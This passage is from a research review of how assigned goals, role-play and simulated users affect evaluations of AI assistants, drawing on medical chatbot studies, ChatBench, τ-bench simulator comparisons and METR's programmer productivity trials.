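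The results from Tempo suggest that this background is useful. Before the week began, participants answered 12 questions about their roles, routines, sources of stress and recent changes in their lives, but not about their goals. Sapkota and colleagues ran the program on the same screenshots with and without these answers. The answers made almost no difference to accuracy, and about four fifths of inferred goals got a positive rating in both versions. But the goals were rated as better reflecting participants' priorities when the program had the answers, with an average of 1.46 compared with 1.16 without them.

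The answers helped, but the program sometimes relied on them too heavily. One participant had to point out that they were not "pivoting to a career as a software engineer". Still, a role-player could not have supplied most of this information, because a written scenario rarely includes a character's daily routine or recent worries.

Assigning the goal can thus make a person's actions easier to read but her answers less useful. Which effect is larger depends on the assistant. A robot arm that receives only joystick movements is unaffected if the participant has no personal history behind the goal. A chatbot that works by asking questions could miss a lot of useful information. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, some participants sent the chatbot incomplete descriptions even though they had the patient's details in writing. Role-players can also only reread the sheet when asked a question,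 so they can't check for and notice a new symptom as a real patient might.

### Teaching people to be readable

Researchers can also change how people express a goal without changing the goal itself. This has been of particular interest in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a method for training AI systems in which people compare pairs of outputs and a program infers a scoring rule that would explain their choices. This inference depends on an assumption about how people turn a goal into a choice, which may be wrong.

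In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people fit the assumption. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid, where each move lost a point, each coin earned one and reaching the destination earned 50. One possible assumption is that people prefer the clip in which the vehicle scores more points. Another, based on *regret*, is that they prefer the clip with fewer bad decisions. These can conflict because a bad decision can turn out well, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins.

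The experimenters assigned all participants the same goal by teaching them the points, then tried three ways of influencing their choices. Displaying each clip's points or regret on the screen made choices fit the matching assumption significantly better. So did teaching people to calculate these quantities themselves. Changing the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly towards counting points, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly move them towards regret.

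Training carried over to a different game for people who had learned to count points, but not for people who had learned to calculate regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. Regret training may also have had less room to help, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well.

A closer fit between people's choices and the program's assumption did not always help the program learn the goal. After people had learned to go by points, their choices matched the points assumption more closely, but the program recovered a good scoring rule from them less reliably than from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to the assumption itself, since choices based on points alone can be consistent with several scoring rules. The training made choices more predictable to someone who knew the goal, but it did not make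 the goal easier to infer. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same difference in robot movements.

Other experimenters may unintentionally do a mild version of this. Participants learn from practice rounds, example prompts and the wording of rating questions how to express what they want in a form the system can use. Someone using the same assistant at home has had none of this help, so she would be harder to read even with the same goal.

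### The missing comparison

No experiment appears to have measured how easy people are to read while varying only whether their goals were assigned or their own. Ho and colleagues varied whether people were trying to inform an observer, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied training, displays and wording, but all their participants had assigned goals. The studies of web searches and everyday computer use looked only at people's own goals.

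A fair comparison would let one person choose a blueprint from a set and give the same blueprint to another person, with the same practice and the same information about the assistant. Researchers could then record the probability that the assistant gives to the correct house after each block. There is no obvious reason to expect a large difference, since both people would have a complete plan and the assistant would have the same list of houses to consider. If one appeared, it would probably come from how carefully each person builds. A finding of no difference would apply only to people whose own goals are as definite as a blueprint, and outsiders often could not tell whether the searchers in Verberne and colleagues' study had goals that definite.

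## What have chatbot studies with assigned questions and roles found?

People using a chatbot often do much worse than the same chatbot does alone. One experiment found this with exam questions and another with medical cases. In both, the experimenters decided what participants should try to find out, so the assignment itself could explain some of the shortfall.

### Exam questions with a chatbot

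Chang and colleagues took the questions for *ChatBench* from three sets of mathematics questions at different levels, one set on physics and one on moral reasoning. In the main study, 650 people recruited online each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Some participants had to try each of the nine questions alone first, and the others went straight to the chatbot. Together with two pilots, the study produced 7,336 conversations about 396 questions.

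The researchers also gave each question to each model 50 times with no person involved. When the models could reply in any form, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who had tried the question first. A company that chose GPT-4o because of the 25-point lead could easily find that it improved users' accuracy less than expected.

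The lead shrank partly because people using GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o by itself. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which someone wrongly answered a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in 36% of them, and a wrong answer or no clear answer in the rest. People had often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out information that a maths problem needed. People also made up for some of Llama's mistakes by choosing the right answer when the chatbot hadn't given it.

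Testing a model alone assumes that a user will give it the question almost word for word and submit its answer. Only 34% of the conversations went like that. The chatbots were still useful. When people answered a question first and then used the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Chang and colleagues caution that people might behave differently if they had not been told what to ask, and this could change the size of the gap. Someone who really wanted to know the answer might describe her problem more fully, which would widen the gap because GPT-4o had more accuracy to recover than Llama. But she might also check the answers more carefully than a ten-cent bonus justifies and catch more of Llama's mistakes, which would narrow it. The experiment shows that a lead on a benchmark can mostly disappear once people are involved,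 but the gap of 5 to 9 points can't be assumed to hold for questions people choose themselves.

### Ten medical cases

In the medical experiment, Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, three models from 2024. When given the whole written case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

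A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

The chatbot users lost information at two points, the first being when they described the case. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, well below their rate when given the full text. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant given a gallstones case never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

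The second loss came after the conversations, which included a relevant condition about twice as often as participants' final answers did. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, hardly better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

The research group concludes on its web page that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The results support this for naming conditions but not for deciding what to do, where chatbot users did about as well as everyone else. A patient's safety probably depends more on going to the right place for care than on knowing the name of the illness.

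### What role-playing could change

All four groups played patients and received the same £2.25, so neither the role nor the low pay can by itself explain why the control group named more conditions. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison among people acting out written cases, but it can't show how large the difference would be among people who are ill, because role-playing may handicap one group more than another. Role-players have no symptoms to check when a chatbot asks about them, which would affect the control group less because web pages don't ask.

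Real patients might leave out symptoms more or less often than the role-players did. In the two conversations about bleeding around the brain, only one participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. Someone whose headache had really struck in the middle of a film would be unlikely to leave that out. But the role-players had a clear account of the illness written by doctors, which real patients don't have. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), a paper on chatbots that question patients, cites earlier research in which patients gave vague descriptions and left out important details unless asked. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, add that patients run symptoms together and emphasize irrelevant details. Role-players may therefore have given the chatbots better information than patients would.

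The effect of fear is just as hard to predict. It might make someone ask more questions and reread the replies, or stop reading at the first alarming word. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. A frightened patient might not make that mistake, although people also put off seeing a doctor because they don't want the problem to be serious.

Low stakes probably matter most for the second loss. Participants had to type in the conditions they had considered and gained nothing by adding another, so some may have read the right one and not bothered to write it down. But the controls answered the same question with no more incentive and still did better.

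Bean and colleagues defend written cases as a way to protect participants and give every group comparable problems. To make the role convincing, they rewrote the cases from the third person to "you" after pilot studies. They also included details about the patient's life that had nothing to do with the illness, so that participants had to work out what was relevant, as patients do. These are good reasons for comparing chatbots this way, but they don't make 34.5% an estimate of how often sick people would get it right.

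Experimenters also choose how people or models must answer, and this can change a score even when no user is involved. Fraile Navarro and colleagues re-examined a study in which a health chatbot had underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That study had made the chatbot choose from four lettered options and had not let it ask questions. On an asthma case, three newer models recommended emergency care every time when they answered in their own words, but only 0 to 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter.

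Free answers aren't always better. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran six models on the original study's 60 cases, accuracy was 81.8% with the exam format and 78.7% when the models replied freely to a patient-style message. Many free replies to the emergency cases told the patient to go to hospital *if* some further symptom was present, which is sensible in a conversation but can't be placed on a four-point scale. Bean and colleagues' models and participants also chose from a fixed list of actions, so their scores might well differ in another format.

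### Patients with symptoms of their own

Two studies published in 2026 tested newer assistants with people describing their own symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) invited Fitbit users in the United States to discuss their symptoms with an assistant built on Google's Gemini. Participants were unpaid, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. Each was randomly assigned to one of five versions of the assistant. One version worked much like an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead. The other four asked follow-up questions or kept the conversation going for a minimum number of turns before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

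The researchers later asked participants what a health professional had diagnosed, and counted the assistant as correct if that was among its five best guesses. Each of the four versions that questioned users was significantly more accurate than the one that let users lead, by 27.57% on average.

This is the best available evidence that role-playing was not the only reason participants in Bean and colleagues' study left out symptoms. People with real symptoms also told the assistant less than it needed when they led the conversation, and the assistant did better when it asked questions. The versions' instructions differed in other ways too, but the extra information is the most likely reason for the improvement. Having the assistant ask questions may therefore improve consumer chatbots, most of which still let the user lead.

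The other study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), had 100 patients at a Boston clinic talk to AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. Doctors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. Eight weeks after the visit, other doctors worked out the final diagnosis from each patient's records. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its first three included it for 75%.

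| | Bean and colleagues | Breda and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | From a written case | The participant's own | The participant's own |
| Models | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Gemini | Gemini 2.5 |
| Who led the conversation | User | User in one version, assistant in four | Assistant |
| Assistant suggested a correct condition | 66–73% | 77.7%, in five guesses | 90%, in up to seven guesses |
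| User named a correct condition | Under 34.5% | Not measured | Not measured |

AMIE's 90% describes the chatbot's list, so the fair comparison is with the 66 to 73% of conversations in which Bean and colleagues' chatbots mentioned a relevant condition. That difference could come from newer models, more guesses, better questions or different illnesses, as well as from the patients being real. Comparing the 90% with the 34.5% doesn't show that real patients do far better than role-players, because the 34.5% describes what users wrote down afterwards.

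Neither study of real patients measured what the patients believed at the end. A patient could have seen the right diagnosis listed fourth of seven and gone home convinced it was the first. These studies therefore provide some evidence about the first of the two losses among real patients, but none about the second. Neither study had a group using a search engine, so they can't show whether real patients would have been better off without the chatbot.

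The studies with real patients also have problems that assigned cases avoid. Doctors who write a case know the answer, but Breda and colleagues had to rely on what participants said their doctors had told them. Some participants had lived with a chronic illness for years and may have described it in terms they had learned from a doctor. At the Boston clinic, no test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, and the doctor received AMIE's list before the appointment. Reading the list may have influenced the doctor's final diagnosis and so accounted for some of its agreement with AMIE.

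The participants were also unusual. Only 1,228 of the roughly 40,000 Fitbit users who enrolled, about 3%, completed a conversation and reported a diagnosis. They were similar to the other enrollees in age, gender and weight, but that doesn't show they described their symptoms equally well. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed to take part. The researchers excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and anyone who had only a phone to chat on. Bean and colleagues used assigned scenarios, so they could include emergencies such as a brain haemorrhage and give them to any participant.

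Having real symptoms isn't quite the same as having one's own goal. The Fitbit users were responding to an app notification, and the consent form told them this was not medical care. Some no doubt wanted to know what was wrong with them, but others may have wanted to see what the new feature did.

The Boston study also shows how an assigned goal can differ from what the person wants. Two patients had to leave the study because they wanted help with matters it excluded, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. In both cases, the clinic had recorded some other reason for the visit. A researcher who wrote test cases from those records would have given the chatbot the wrong problem both times.

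### Simulated patients and simulated customers

When researchers replace participants with a simulated user, they assign its behaviour as well as its goal. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, the simulated patient has a set of facts, a list of topics to raise and a condition for raising each one. It normally brings up at most one new topic per turn. Real patients can mention everything at once or forget why they came.

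Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. They told it to use everyday language, to have no medical knowledge and not to invent symptoms. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. They also varied much less than the humans did. For 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

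A simulator that succeeds too often could still be useful if it had trouble with the same cases as people. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a line relating people's scores to simulated patients' scores across cases. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one case than another, people did too. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for the three chatbots. With only ten cases per chatbot, the margins of error are too wide to rule out a modest relationship, but nobody could have used these simulations to find the cases where people needed protecting.

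Training a simulator on real conversations makes it match real users more closely. Chang and colleagues first had GPT-4o play their participants without extra training, and it made too few of the mistakes that people make. They then trained it on the participants' conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy on each question rose from 0.41 to 0.63 when the chatbot was GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 when it was Llama.

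The improvement is less impressive when compared with simply giving the chatbot the question, without a user. That already gave a correlation of 0.61 for Llama, so the trained simulator added almost nothing. It added more for GPT-4o, where the correlation without a user was 0.49. The simulator had also learned from people answering assigned questions for small bonuses. If the assignment made those people hasty or vague, the simulator will have learned to imitate that.

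Sounding human is an easier test to pass. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, built 44 simulated patients and asked people to distinguish their answers from those of real patients. People recognised the simulated answers less often than they would have by guessing. But a simulated patient could sound real and still tell a chatbot far more than a real patient would, which would make the chatbot look better than it is.

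Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The tasks came from τ-bench, a standard test in which an AI agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% of the time with the easiest.

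The simulators were easier customers than people, giving their details all at once and rarely complaining. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Short turns made up 1% of GPT-4o's turns and 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how people differ from simulators, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

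Participants also disagreed with τ-bench's answer key, which passes an agent only if the company's database ends up in exactly the expected state. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passing ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The key is surely too strict in places, since a request can have more than one good solution and an agent may be right to refuse it. But participants were playing a role and had no real trip at stake, so they may also have been easy to satisfy, and neither the key nor their ratings show what a real customer would have accepted.

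Tests with simulated users can understate an agent's success rate with real people as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the shop tasks according to how often an agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

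Some of the first difference is probably due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The tasks chosen because the agent failed all five runs therefore include some where it was unlucky, and it would probably have done better in another five runs with the same simulator too. Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the simulated success rate averages 50% across all of them, not far from the 45.2% with people.

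The differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator's results were further from the second group's. A study with a single simulated customer can't detect a gap like this. The success rate also depended on the simulator, rising from 67.0% to 75.9% when a different model played the customer with the same agent.

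Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research*, are more optimistic. They re-ran ten published studies of assistants with simulated participants and report that they reproduced the main conclusions. Reproducing a conclusion is a less demanding test than predicting a success rate. For instance, a language model could work out, without imitating anyone, that people prefer a soft chime to an abrupt interruption. The published studies may also have been in its training data. Xuan and colleagues mainly propose simulation for early design, before researchers involve people, which seems reasonable.

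Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that benchmark researchers use simulators to compare many agents, then have people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This would catch an agent that does well only with cooperative customers. These checks matter for training too, because developers also train assistants on conversations with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that most of this work relies on role-playing language models.

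The people in these comparisons were also playing a role. Zhou and colleagues' participants received a written request, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle, and acted as the customer. A simulator that matched them perfectly would imitate people paid to act as customers rather than people who actually needed a flight.

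## Does letting people bring their own tasks solve the problem?

If assigned goals make people behave differently, researchers can let participants bring their own tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried this twice with programmers. It worked well the first time, but by the second, many programmers relied on AI and withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without it.

### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

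Becker and colleagues ran METR's first trial between February and June 2025 with 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers forecast how long each bug fix or other task on their lists would take with and without AI, and a coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 136 tasks on which they could use any AI tool or none, and 110 on which they could not use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude models.

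The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The coin flip had to come after the list. If programmers had known the result first, they could have picked tasks that suited AI whenever they were allowed to use it. The forecasts also had to come first, because Becker and colleagues used them to correct for difficulty. They fitted the equation

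log *T* = α + β × AI + δ × log *F* + ε,

where *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 otherwise. β compares tasks with the same forecast. A β of 0.174, for example, would mean that tasks took 19% longer with AI, since *e*^0.174 ≈ 1.19.

The correction changed the estimate considerably. Without it, tasks appeared to take 34% longer with AI, partly because random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in that group. This imbalance can't occur when everyone does the same task.

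The tasks were real work but an imperfect sample of it. Becker and colleagues asked for tasks of up to two hours and had people split longer ones. "It was the same set of tasks, but sampled from the small end," one programmer said. The trial also left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Small, well-defined tasks may suit AI, but they may suit experts even better, so it isn't clear which way this selection affected the result. The programmers chose their own goals but still knew what the researchers were studying, and several said that being in an experiment sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive.

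Programmers left few tasks undone. They deliberately dropped 24, most often because the tasks proved too hard, and didn't get to another 13. Those 13 were split almost evenly between the two conditions, and among programmers who got to all of their tasks, tasks still took 21% longer with AI. One warning sign was that a programmer said after the trial that they probably wouldn't join another, because they didn't want to give up AI on half of their work.

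### When people won't work without the tool

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

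METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

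This is a *selection effect*, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five. If she submits all ten, AI cuts the average time by 25%, from 120 minutes to 90. If she withholds four of the five that AI speeds up, AI cuts the average for the remaining six by only 8%, from 120 minutes to 110.

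The 8% estimate is correct for the six tasks she submitted, because random assignment makes the comparison among them internally valid. It is wrong only as a description of her work as a whole, and more careful randomization wouldn't fix that.

Abandoning tasks after the coin flip is a bigger problem, because it makes the comparison unfair. If our programmer gives up on hard tasks only when she can't use AI, the tasks she finishes by hand will be easier than the ones she finishes with AI, and AI will look slower than it is. Some of METR's programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

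METR thinks these problems mostly hide benefits of AI, which would make its estimates a lower bound. This is reasonable if programmers can tell which tasks AI speeds up, but in the 2025 trial they were wrong even about whether it sped them up on average. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to estimate that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest, so the forecasts seem somewhat informative. But TFD picked the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a bigger difference, and did not calculate margins of error.

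TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing work. If half the work was missing, and that half resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall saving would rise from 6% to 20%, which gives some idea of how much selection could matter. But the programmer who avoided 20-hour tasks expected AI to save 90% of the time on them, far more than in TFD's most favourable cases, and nobody can estimate the saving on tasks that never entered the data.

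AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, as METR believes. The returning programmers' results moved in that direction even though selection probably biased them in the opposite direction. The size of the increase is unknown.

### What METR did next

METR listed six options for future studies. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, or randomise people instead of tasks. It could study records of ordinary use, use questionnaires or test AI agents working alone. It could also go back to giving everybody a fixed task.

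METR has since tried at least two of these. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR is wary of such answers because the programmers in its 2025 trial had overestimated their gains by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest increases in the value of their work. Surveys are also subject to selection bias, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

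The latest result, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), reports a pilot in which every participant had the same assigned goal. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a language model extra training. Each used either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, chosen at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

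Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so the main reason for staying out of the study was gone. Researchers can do the same with people's own tasks by comparing two assistants that participants would be happy to use. But such a study doesn't answer the original question of how much AI helps compared with no AI. The pilot measures only how much a newer model adds to an older one on a single task.

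### A web server in 2022

Fixed-task trials of AI coding tools predate METR's trial. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the web-server experiment that Becker and colleagues discuss. In May and June 2022, the researchers recruited 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggests code as people type. Everyone had to write a toy web server that passed 12 automatic tests. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took (95% confidence interval for the reduction 21% to 89%).

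The studies behind this result and METR's first one differed in almost every respect, not just in who chose the tasks, so comparing them doesn't establish that AI helps people with assigned tasks and hinders them with their own.

| | Web server, 2022 | Own projects, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The same for everyone | 246 different tasks |
| Programmers | Freelancers new to the code | Contributors for five years on average |
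| Existing code | A short outline | 1.1 million lines on average |
| AI tool | GitHub Copilot | Mostly Cursor with Claude |
| Pay | $20 to $160, more for finishing sooner | $150 an hour |
| Finished when | 12 tests pass | Programmer and reviewer are satisfied |
| Time with AI | 55.8% less | 19% more |

Familiarity with the work probably explains some of the gap. In the 2025 trial, AI slowed programmers more on the kinds of task they had often done before. All of these tasks were the programmers' own, so ownership can't explain that difference. Peng and colleagues likewise found that less experienced programmers gained more from Copilot.

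The test of success probably also explains part of the difference in results. A freelancer could stop as soon as the 12 tests passed, however ugly the code. The programmers in the 2025 trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify AI-written code. They cared about the code's quality partly because the projects were theirs, so ownership may have affected the results by raising their standards. But an employer with strict reviewers could impose the same standards on an assigned task.

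The contrast is more surprising because the 2025 tools were much more capable. But a very basic web server, as Becker and colleagues point out, resembles a lot of the code that AI models learn from, unlike a bug in a ten-year-old project.

People also dropped out of the fixed-task trial. Only 35 programmers in each group finished, and the average times include only them. But because everyone had the same assignment, Peng and colleagues could count the dropouts, while METR had to rely on programmers to report that they had held tasks back.

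### The tool changes what people choose

Even people who withhold nothing may bring different tasks once they have an assistant. METR (2026) explains why this matters with the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, she spends four hours writing four documents and four hours making four program changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time each program change takes. She still spends half the day on each kind of work, so she now writes four documents and makes eight program changes.

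How much faster AI makes her depends on which tasks we measure. Her old tasks took eight hours and would take six with AI, so she is 33% faster. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, so she is 50% faster. If the value of her day is the square root of documents times changes, it rises 41%, from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.7.

METR shows that the gain in value lies between the other two figures whenever people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. The gap between the figures can be large. If program changes had taken five hours by hand and AI had cut that to one, the gain would be 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. In the extreme case, people do something only because AI has made it easy, which METR calls a "Cadillac task". For example, someone might have an agent build an elaborate chart of her expenses that she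 would never have made by hand and hardly looks at afterwards.

People may list different tasks as their own depending on when the researcher asks. A list made before they get the assistant misses the things it lets them do for the first time. If they make the list after getting used to it, the comparison without AI includes work that nobody would have done by hand. METR suspects that the tasks in both of its trials where programmers brought their own work fell somewhere in between, because the programmers chose them without knowing whether they could use AI.

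Tasks that people choose with an assistant in mind are still their own, since even outside experiments, people choose what to do partly by what is easy. But these tasks will tend to be ones the assistant is good at.

### Ten personal goals

In *JUMPSTARTER*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked ten participants to each bring a goal from their own life that they meant to pursue within six months. One wanted to organise a family reunion, one to prepare for the law school admission test and one to start a YouTube channel. The researchers' program, JumpStarter, breaks a goal into small steps, prompts the user for the information each step needs and drafts things such as emails and schedules. Each participant spent up to 25 minutes planning their goal with JumpStarter and up to 25 with ChatGPT, in random order.

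Each person used both programs on the same goal, so differences in difficulty between goals didn't favor either program, even though a law school test is harder to prepare for than a game night. People had already thought about their goal by the time they used the second program, but each program came second about equally often.

Success was harder to judge because a task like planning a family reunion has no correct answer. Participants rated the plans themselves, giving JumpStarter's an average of 5.9 out of 7 and ChatGPT's 3.3. They also found JumpStarter less work to use. But they knew which program was which, and some had heard about the study by word of mouth, so they may have rated the new program generously. They also gave their ratings straight after the session. Zhang and colleagues could have asked them six months later whether, for example, the reunion had taken place.

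Letting people bring their own tasks also raises privacy problems. A useful plan for a reunion involves relatives, money and perhaps an old quarrel. To protect the participants, Zhang and colleagues are not releasing the raw logs or the materials related to people's goals, so nobody else can check whether the plans deserved their ratings. The METR data that TFD reanalysed were much easier to share because the programmers worked on public software. Researchers who study health or family life will seldom have that advantage.

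To test more goals, Zhang and colleagues combined 13 goals from their human participants with 47 written by a language model, and gave each to simulated users with varying personalities. The same model also scored the results, and JumpStarter averaged 4.27 out of 7 to ChatGPT's 3.75. This lead is much smaller than the one JumpStarter's plans had in the human ratings, but the two can't be compared directly because the simulation's score combines several ratings. The simulation also turned the participants' own goals back into assigned ones, since a person's wish to hold a reunion becomes a written scenario like any other once a researcher gives it to a simulated user.

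### Keeping own tasks comparable

The simplest way to reduce these drawbacks is to combine participants' own tasks with assigned ones, as Russell and Grimes recommended for web search. For example, each participant could bring three tasks and also do two standard ones. Researchers can score the standard tasks against an answer key and use the results to check whether one group happened to contain better programmers. The participants' own tasks show whether the assistant copes with what people really want.

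Participants should also write down the goal, and what would count as reaching it, before they see the assistant. Otherwise someone who wanted a quiet week by a lake may see a polished plan for a city break and decide that it is what she had in mind. METR's programmers wrote their tasks down, but a task can still expand after it is written down. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, although this could be chance (P = 0.16), and one said he did optional extras that he would have skipped without AI.

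A change of goal can be a good result rather than a fault in the experiment. The woman looking for a brown leather jacket may see a suede one and really prefer it, in which case the assistant did well to show it to her. Researchers can ask people at the end whether their goal changed and why, then score the result against both the original and revised goals. If an assistant does badly on the original goals and well on the revised ones, researchers should read the conversations to find out whether it helped people discover what they wanted or talked them into something easier.

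Randomising after people choose their tasks remains essential, but researchers also need to know which tasks people left out. They could ask participants to list everything they expect to do that week, including anything they refuse to submit, and to forecast how long each task will take. This would at least show how many tasks are missing and how much people expected AI to help with them.

Researchers could also make people more willing to submit tasks they dread. Suppose a programmer dreads doing certain tasks by hand, and the researcher gives those tasks an 80% chance of being done with AI instead of 50%. Out of 100 such tasks, about 80 will be done with AI and 20 without. The researcher then counts each of the 80 results 1.25 times and each of the 20 five times, so that both sets represent all 100 tasks. The estimate is less precise because a few tasks carry so much weight, but it may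 be more useful than a precise estimate that leaves out the dreaded tasks.

### Giving one person's goal to another

These measures make studies of people's own tasks fairer, but they don't show whether it matters that the tasks are people's own. To test that, researchers need to keep the task the same and vary whether the participant chose it. In a *yoked design*, one participant freely chooses a goal and the experimenter assigns the same goal to another.

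The researcher would first have each participant write down a goal and a test of success. The researcher would then randomly assign participants to pursue their own goal, someone else's goal, or a standard task the researcher wrote. Everyone would have the same assistant and amount of time. A judge would apply the written test without knowing whose goal it was, since people might be more lenient with their own results.

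Suppose that 70% of people succeed with their own goals, 60% succeed when they receive those same goals from others, and 52% succeed with the standard tasks. (These figures are invented.) A researcher who compared only own goals and standard tasks would find a difference of 18 percentage points. The middle group divides it in two:

70 − 52 = (70 − 60) + (60 − 52) = 10 + 8.

The goals are the same in the first bracket, so the 10-point difference comes from whether people were pursuing their own goals. In the second bracket, nobody is pursuing their own goals, so the 8-point difference comes from the goals themselves. The goals people brought are somewhat easier here than the standard tasks. The 8-point difference depends entirely on which standard tasks the researcher wrote, and easier ones could eliminate or reverse it.

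Small studies can't reliably detect such differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference at the usual significance level, the researcher would need about 350 people in each of the two groups. The 8-point difference would require about 600 in each.

The 10 points also include effects other than ownership. A stranger who receives the goal of the woman with the motorcycle won't have her background knowledge, so if he does worse, it may be because he cares less or because he knows less. She also chose a goal that suited her, while he may never have been on a motorcycle.

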